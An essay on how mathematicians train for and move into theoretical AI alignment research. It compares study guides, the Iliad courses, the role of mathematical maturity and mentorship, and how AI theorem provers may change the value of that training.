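| Theory of computation | Computability | Algorithms, NP-completeness | Complexity theory | Partly assumed, partly taught |
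| Machine learning | Yes | Yes, building models from scratch | Yes, mainly theory | Assumed and taught |
| Decision or game theory | Both | Game theory | Both | Decision theory |
| Logic | Yes, including provability logic | Main ideas only | – | Löb's theorem |
| Linear algebra and calculus | – | Yes, at length | – | Assumed |
| Information theory | – | Yes | One chapter | Assumed |
| Markov decision processes | – | – | Yes, at length | Taught |
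| Functional analysis | – | – | Four chapters | – |
| Category theory | – | – | Four parts of a textbook | – |
| Biology and economics | – | Yes | – | – |

Kosoy presumably leaves out linear algebra and calculus because she takes them for granted, since nobody could work through her chapters on functional analysis without knowing both. The guides therefore agree on more than their contents pages suggest. The subjects they share are close to the basics that recur across the research agendas, so a student who hasn't chosen an agenda can safely begin with them.

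The recommendations of particular books deserve less weight. Soares, Wentworth and Kosoy each say that they haven't read or haven't finished some of the books on their own lists. Another researcher, who joined MIRI in 2015, admits that they have read hardly any of the books on MIRI's list.

### Should students skip analysis?

Wentworth argues for breadth on the grounds that the first course in a subject teaches which questions to ask and which tools exist, and later courses add less. He also argues that researchers need tools from other fields, because a field's hardest problems would no longer be so puzzling if its own tools were enough for them. He suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them.

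Breadth in this sense can still require studying a subject several times. Wentworth read three textbooks and took four courses before he felt he had learned linear algebra and its applications well.

Wentworth is much less keen on pure mathematics. He calls a first analysis course mostly useless in practice, apart from the training in proofs, and says that later applied courses review the useful parts. One reader objected that real analysis, abstract algebra and topology are among the hardest undergraduate courses at most universities, so it is odd to call them introductory. Wentworth accepted that his own college, Harvey Mudd, was unusual in teaching them early. He advised students elsewhere to go straight to graduate-level courses, though he added that this wouldn't suit everyone.

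Wentworth's advice works for his own subject, natural latents, where a student can learn to prove results without a course in analysis. A student who followed it strictly would struggle with the general theorems of infra-Bayesianism, which do need analysis. Kosoy's list omits the causal models and statistical mechanics that Wentworth considers important. Wentworth himself says that researchers tend to recommend the path they took, and that different paths go with different kinds of work.

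His advice is weakest on proofs. He insists that alignment theorists must be comfortable writing them, but many students learn how in an analysis course, and anyone who skips it needs to practise elsewhere. One reader suggested an interactive textbook in which a proof assistant checks the exercises, but two years later was amused at having called it a "very thorough foundation".

Other readers questioned the emphasis on breadth. One recommended studying one to three small topics in extreme depth, because deep knowledge can change how a person sees unrelated problems. For example, someone who knows formal grammar theory well can guess how easy it will be to attack a program that reads a given file format. If the format allows unlimited nesting, the program must keep a stack of unfinished items, and an attacker can influence that stack through the file. Another reader thought the list was too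 long for anyone to cover in a reasonable time, and advised students to find an experienced mentor who could tell them what to learn next.

### Introductory courses and fixed points

Scott Garrabrant gives two answers to people who ask what mathematics they need for agent foundations, and Soares's guide has included both since 2019. First, he has found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and later classes much less helpful. Second, he tells people to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed-point theorems. He considers the two answers very similar because fixed-point theorems occur throughout mathematics.

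The simplest fixed-point theorem requires only first-year calculus. Suppose *f* is continuous and sends every number from 0 to 1 to a number from 0 to 1. Then *f*(*x*) − *x* is at least 0 when *x* is 0 and at most 0 when *x* is 1, so it equals 0 at some point from 0 to 1, and *f* leaves that point unchanged. Brouwer's theorem extends this to more dimensions and is usually taught in a topology course. Versions for infinite-dimensional spaces are part of functional analysis.

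The second answer is more demanding than the first and leads into subjects that Wentworth would skip. MIRI recommends Garrabrant's problem set, "Fixed Point Exercises". Working through it is probably a better way to start than trying to learn every theorem.

The researcher who joined MIRI in 2015 also favours breadth, but within mathematics. Their advice to someone who wants a philosophically solid understanding of how minds work amounts to learning every field of mathematics, with some extra attention to subjects such as logic, probability and optimisation. Wentworth would rather have the same student spend some of that time studying cells and markets.

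### How long it takes

Wentworth estimates that most of the material in his guide took him five to six years, spanning a year or two of high school and all of college. He doubts anyone could save more than a year or two without much better teaching materials. One reader thought people studying on their own could go twice as fast. Wentworth found this plausible for some people but not most, and warned that it could also take much longer, since he had covered far more in college than the vast majority of people he knew.

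The courses are much shorter. Gergely and Kōshin asked for four hours a week, half of it for problems, for a total of 24 hours. Iliad's April course had 20 modules, each a day of about 6.5 hours, for a total of 130 hours. Iliad also offered an accelerated three-week version in August (*Announcing*, 2026). The Fields Institute course has 36 hours of lectures over 12 weeks, plus a research project.

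These figures are consistent with Wentworth's, because the courses are mostly for people who already have several years of university mathematics. They also cover each subject quickly. In one day on agent foundations, Iliad's students meet coherence arguments, Löb's theorem, tiling agents, logical induction and two decision theories. A day is enough to find out which of these topics they want to study, but not to learn the proofs behind logical induction.

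Kosoy and Soares give no estimates. The researcher who joined MIRI in 2015 said that anyone planning to spend two years learning all the mathematics and then ask MIRI for a job should first discuss the plan with somebody there. This is good advice for any of the longer lists, because a student could spend two years preparing for an agenda that changes or turns out not to suit them.

### What participants thought of the Iliad course

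Lang and colleagues report that people who took the April course generally liked it, would recommend it and thought anything similar would be hard to find. But teaching quality varied, and some participants weren't convinced by the choice of topics. During the course, Iliad had the impression that students liked exercises, coding and a mix of activities. Szucs and his co-organiser also built their course around problem sets, because in their experience these get people to the point of using the material.

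The notes on agency have drawn criticism too. They state that any agent that reliably avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it had a utility function. Elliott Thornley, who had argued in 2023 that no theorem establishes this, commented that he was surprised the notes repeated the claim without mentioning his objection. Someone replied that his point was true and important, but that people find such arguments convincing mainly because the axioms seem right for many real tasks. Even if that is right, a student who read only the notes would get a false idea of what has been proved.

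### Does following a guide lead to better research?

None of the guides offers evidence that people who followed it did better research than people who didn't. Wentworth recommends breadth because he traces his main ideas about alignment to many different subjects, but he can't know which ideas he would have had if he had studied fewer subjects in more depth. One reader who had followed much the same programme returned to the guide four years later and said that the programme had been enjoyable and useful for modelling the world, but that it remained to be seen whether it helped to improve the world.

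Iliad's feedback measures whether participants were satisfied, not what they later discovered. The six-week course refunded $25 of its $200 fee for each week a participant attended and the last $50 for completing it, so even a high completion rate would be weak evidence that the mathematics was useful. The Fields Institute course comes closer to a test, because the whole grade depends on a project that should aim to contribute something new. Even successful projects would not show that the course had helped, since students who can finish a hard mathematics course might have done good research anyway. To find out, an organiser with more suitable applicants than places could admit them by lottery and, a few years later, compare the research of those admitted with that of those turned away.

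## Is mathematical maturity a barrier to entry, and how do mathematicians retrain?

The study guides list subjects to learn, but the people who run training programmes often care more about how well an applicant thinks mathematically. Lacking this ability is a much greater barrier to theoretical alignment research than lacking advanced courses, because contributors have to judge unfamiliar definitions and prove new results. Many mathematicians may find the mathematics easier than choosing a question that matters or finding a supervisor.

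### Thinking mathematically and knowing theorems

Mathematical maturity, the ability to work with unfamiliar definitions and proofs, is different from knowing many theorems. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, drew a similar distinction in a reply to the question *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?* (2019). RAISE, a project to build online courses in AI safety, including one on logic, set theory and computability, had recently shut down. Shah wrote that courses in mathematical maturity already existed, and that "while mathematical thinking is extremely useful, mathematical knowledge mostly isn't". He thought mathematical knowledge was more useful for MIRI's kind of research, but probably still not very useful.

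When somebody asked what he meant, Shah said that knowing Pythagoras's theorem is knowledge, while being able to prove it from first principles is thinking. Thinking doesn't have to involve proofs or formulas. Another of his examples is working out that outliers affect a mean more than a median. If five people earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £40,000, the mean and median are both £30,000. If the richest then gets a £1 million raise, the mean rises to £230,000 but the median stays the same.

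An open problem in Levine's survey shows why research needs this ability. The loss of a deep linear network falls in steps during training, and Levine asks whether some version of the learning coefficient rises as the loss falls. The usual definition works only at a minimum, but the plateaus between the steps lie near saddle points, from which the loss can go up or down. Anyone attempting the problem must therefore first choose a definition. One option is to take the nearby parameters whose loss is within *ε* of the saddle's, above or below, and measure the power of *ε* at which their volume shrinks.

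A mathematician would probably test this on the smallest network, which predicts *abx* when the right answer is *x* and has the loss ½(*ab* − 1)².

- **At the saddle (0, 0),** the loss is ½. Nearby, it stays within *ε* of ½ when *ab* is roughly between −*ε* and *ε*. The area of this region shrinks like *ε* log(1/*ε*), by the same calculation as for *a*²*b*², so the power is 1.
- **At a solution, where *ab* = 1,** the loss is below *ε* when *ab* is within √(2*ε*) of 1. The area shrinks like √*ε*, so the power is ½.

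The number falls from 1 to ½ instead of rising, so either this is the wrong definition or the pattern doesn't hold in the smallest network. The test needs only a little calculus, and knowing Hironaka's theorem wouldn't help anyone think of it.

People seem to develop mathematical maturity mainly by struggling with hard problems. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) describes how Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, spent his first eight months of graduate school reading theory. He felt more and more overwhelmed and begged his adviser, Peter Sarnak, for a problem. After he solved it, Sarnak gave him a series of much harder ones, most of which he couldn't solve. Sarnak wanted him to learn exactly what made them hard. Tsimerman is not a typical student, but organisers of alignment courses have also found that exercises work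 well.

### Do mathematicians have a head start?

One writer talked privately with more than 20 AI safety researchers about moving into theoretical work. Almost all of them agreed that mathematicians rarely have trouble learning machine learning, while people without a mathematical background often struggle with prerequisites such as linear algebra. They also agreed that contributors probably don't need the deepest parts of graduate mathematics. The writer gives the example of MIRI's early research, which relied heavily on logic. Scott Garrabrant had no doctorate in the subject, and the concepts he used were closer to the level of a recent graduate than a new PhD.

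This is more convincing for agent foundations than for singular learning theory, where new theorems usually require some algebraic geometry. It is also the opinion of people already in the field, who may overrate the kind of training they had.

Others think the scarce ability is conceptual. In the early 2010s, people at MIRI often said that alignment might look like a programming problem but was more of a mathematics problem, and they tried to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. One researcher who has since left the field says alignment is more of a philosophical problem. He thinks progress requires people to live with unresolved questions for years and be willing to replace their basic concepts, and that pointing newcomers to the parts that matter doesn't seem to work. In 2019, one of RAISE's critics similarly expected the most valuable contributions to come from asking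 questions that nobody had yet thought to ask, a skill that is hard to teach.

Mathematical habits could lead people away from the important questions. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who thinks many unsolved problems in AI safety are "substantively mathematical" and mathematicians have unusual leverage over them. But he also says mathematicians tend to cope with heavy things by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles". A problem simplified into a good puzzle may no longer have much to do with AI.

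The two sides disagree mainly about which ability is scarcer, and nobody has measured how scarce either is. Developing logical induction took both abilities, because its inventors had to think of a market in mathematical sentences and then prove that a suitable one exists. This suggests that mathematical maturity is necessary for such work but not sufficient.

### Who gets into the Iliad programmes

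Iliad says it selects applicants on "estimated mathematical strength". Its April 2026 Intensive had 40 applicants and a cohort of 16. The organisers mainly look for mathematical expertise, which usually comes from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, but they also consider research experience, general competence and motivation.

The formal requirements were lower than this suggests. One person who had taken two calculus courses and one in probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, asked whether they knew enough mathematics. An organiser replied that they would probably have got into the April course, but that he couldn't predict how the standard would change. That background is well short of a mathematics degree, but anyone who can learn real analysis alone already has a good deal of mathematical maturity, so the reply doesn't mean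 that Iliad would admit people who struggle with proofs.

The Iliad Fellowship, which offers about three months of mentored research, is much more selective. The organiser said it was hard to get in without substantial research experience in a mathematical field or a strong performance in the Intensive. Most competitive candidates have a doctorate or are working on one, although Iliad doesn't require one. Fellows in the autumn cohort got $6,000 a month for travel and housing, while people on the Intensive got $5,000 in total.

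Demand has grown since April. Iliad (2026) announced three extra Fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December, because of the number and quality of its applicants. The organisers also expected the Intensive to become more competitive, even though the number of places was increasing.

Iliad's admissions show what it thinks a good researcher needs, but not whether it is right. Because Iliad selects for mathematical strength, few people with weak mathematics take the course, so nobody can compare how they and stronger students do afterwards. The 40% acceptance rate also leaves out everyone who never applied because they assumed they weren't good enough.

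### Four ways in

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley wrote a short guide for doctoral students in mathematics who couldn't easily move there. The researcher advises them to read an article and a book about the risks of AI, followed by three to ten technical papers from CHAI's bibliography. They should then either publish at a leading machine learning conference or write up their own technical ideas for controlling superintelligent AI. If the writing impresses people at a research group, the researcher suggests asking for a visit. The guide doesn't recommend any further mathematics courses. One of the three groups it lists, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024.

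Daniel Murfet, who had spent much of his career on algebraic geometry and also worked on logic, looked for a way to study deep learning with the mathematics he already knew. He told AXRP that the Go program AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws had convinced him that deep learning might have deep scientific content. He opened Watanabe's book on algebraic geometry and statistics, but at first he thought its main claim couldn't possibly be true, and he put the book away.

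Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later helped produce Iliad's course materials, emailed Murfet to ask how the theory could apply to alignment. Murfet didn't answer the first email, and when he did reply, he said he didn't think the theory was useful for alignment. But he kept reading about alignment, and by mid-2023 he had some ideas for studying how structure develops inside a network, by analogy with developmental biology.

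Murfet's reasons for doing mathematics had also changed. He used to be motivated by the thought that a discovery might have come decades later without him, but less so once he expected AI systems to do the same work in 20 seconds for a few cents' worth of electricity. He had to learn some statistics, but most of his training was still useful. Tsimerman recommends the same strategy within mathematics: become an expert in one area, then take that expertise to another where people haven't yet used it.

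Levine's survey is for mathematicians who want to try the field before committing to it. He invites them to practise what he calls civic mathematics, choosing problems for their potential benefit to humanity as well as their beauty. Each section ends with at least one open problem that should be accessible to a mathematician with no AI safety experience. An online repository, Math for AI Safety, gives the full background and accepts solutions, corrections and new problems.

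Many of the problems include a small first case. One problem is to find how long a proof two copies of FairBot must be able to search for before they cooperate. Levine suggests first programming a search in a weak proof system for two specific agents, then recording the smallest limit on proof length at which they cooperate. Another problem is to determine whether the simplest networks (as measured by the learning coefficient) that add numbers on a clock face must use an algorithm that people can read from the weights. Its first case is a clock with five hours and a network with nine hidden neurons.

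The repository appeared only in September 2026, so it is too early to judge its results. It began with more than 100 pages of open problems that Claude and GPT had generated while Levine was writing the survey. Somebody still has to decide which of these problems are important, and newcomers will find that hard.

**Joining an AI company.** Jacob Tsimerman shocked many colleagues when he announced at the Fields Medal ceremony that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he is leaving the University of Toronto and considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. He told Quanta that mathematicians could help explain how systems of AI agents behave and prove that they won't act in unintended ways.

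Few people could follow Tsimerman's path, and not everyone thinks they should try. One academic mathematician complains that leading researchers are going to OpenAI without having thought about the risk of extinction for even five minutes. He believes it would be much easier to persuade a substantial share of them to stay away from AI companies than to do alignment research. He names Tsimerman as one of the very few academic mathematicians who write publicly about the risk, so the complaint isn't aimed at him. Still, a mathematician who joins an AI company doesn't necessarily improve safety.

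### Too few mentors

The CHAI researcher wrote the guide because more people were asking for personal mentoring than the group could help. The shortage of mentors also limits the supply of new ones, who have to come from people already in the field.

It also affects well-qualified people. In 2026, a mathematical physicist leaving a postdoctoral job for AI safety reported that the learning theory team at Resolution, an alignment research organisation, had received so many applications that it had stopped taking new ones. Managers there were spending their hiring time on less developed areas. This is one person's account of one team, but it fits the general pattern that there are far more jobs in applied alignment research than in theory.

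The writer who talked to more than 20 researchers describes a way around this. A newcomer studies one researcher's agenda, sends that researcher a short summary and an idea for how to help, and asks for an hour of mentoring a week. With an endorsement from a respected researcher, the newcomer can then apply for a grant to work independently for a few months.

The researchers disagreed about when to try independent research. Some would encourage it straight after a first degree, because it gives people the most time to think about alignment. Others thought this was too early, since most successful independent researchers learned how to do research in academia, and new graduates would compete with them for grants. Waiting seems safer for anyone without a mentor, because theoretical work gives little feedback and a beginner could spend months on a badly chosen problem without realising it.

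They also disagreed about doctorates. The more applied researchers wanted people to get into a good programme in computer science or machine learning, while the more theoretical ones were happier with mathematics or philosophy, provided the student had plenty of freedom. A mathematician who hopes to do theory therefore has little reason to start a second degree just to change fields.

### Do AI provers make the training less valuable?

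Tsimerman told Quanta in July 2026 that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because the careers they would be preparing for may not exist. By December, an AI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. If AI systems can prove such things, one can fairly ask why anyone should spend years learning to write proofs.

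Yudhister Kumar made an optimistic case for alignment theory in *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* (May 2026). He predicted that by early 2027 an OpenAI model would prove almost any well-specified statement more efficiently than nearly every human expert. He also thought AI was improving faster at mathematics than at automating AI research. If so, there will be a period when our ability to verify and understand AI systems grows faster than their capabilities. To use this period well, people would need better ways to turn safety questions into precise statements. He knew of almost nobody building the infrastructure to turn more than $100 million of computing credits into mathematics relevant to safety.

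Commenters questioned whether safety would benefit more than capabilities. One reply was that developers can improve capabilities by trying many things and keeping what works, whereas a safety method has to work every time. That is a good reason to want theory for safety, but developers could still use the same theory to build stronger systems. For example, a full understanding of singular learning theory might lead to better training algorithms.

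A more serious objection is that proofs aren't the bottleneck. One commenter said there were basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with the arrival of advanced AI. He argued that in most sciences, reducing a question to a precise mathematical problem is already most of the work. Another thought that an AI could be superhuman at proving things and still be unable to invent good mathematical concepts, and that alignment needs conceptual insight more than further guarantees.

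Kumar accepted much of this. He agreed that some questions, such as how to formalise the properties of minds, are far from being stated precisely. But he thought others were closer, including how to break a neural network into circuits. He also argued that making proofs easier to produce helps people develop concepts, because a theorist can quickly find out what a proposed definition implies.

Levine's problem about plateaus illustrates what AI provers would change. A prover could calculate the relevant number for dozens of candidate definitions, far more than a person would have the patience to try, but the mathematician would still have to decide which definition captures something important about learning. Kosoy and Pathak's work on bandits with GPT-6 Astra already followed this pattern.

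In pure mathematics, too, people for now need mathematical maturity to find the important idea in an AI's proof and to judge whether the theorem answers the right question. In summer 2026, an OpenAI model found the first example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. The result connected two earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly published a simpler version and built on it. Thom told The Washington Post that the AI had solved the problem in a very clever way, but that the new concepts came from people engaging with the proof. Melanie Matchett Wood, who helped write a human version of another OpenAI proof, said that the best models explain the easy parts at length and the hard ones only briefly.

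Both observations date from August, and models have improved since, so neither shows a permanent limit. But at present, AI provers seem to make it less valuable to prove routine results and know many techniques, and more valuable to have good judgement about definitions.

But people have usually acquired that judgement by proving things themselves, and students who hand every exercise to an AI may never develop it. Daniel Litt, a colleague of Tsimerman's at Toronto, warned a meeting of mathematicians at OpenAI in August that human expertise in mathematics could disappear entirely if there were too little incentive to keep experts around. He considers this unlikely, but thinks mathematicians urgently need to adapt. Such a loss would be especially damaging to alignment theory, because nobody could check whether a theorem about an AI system's safety means what people need it to mean.
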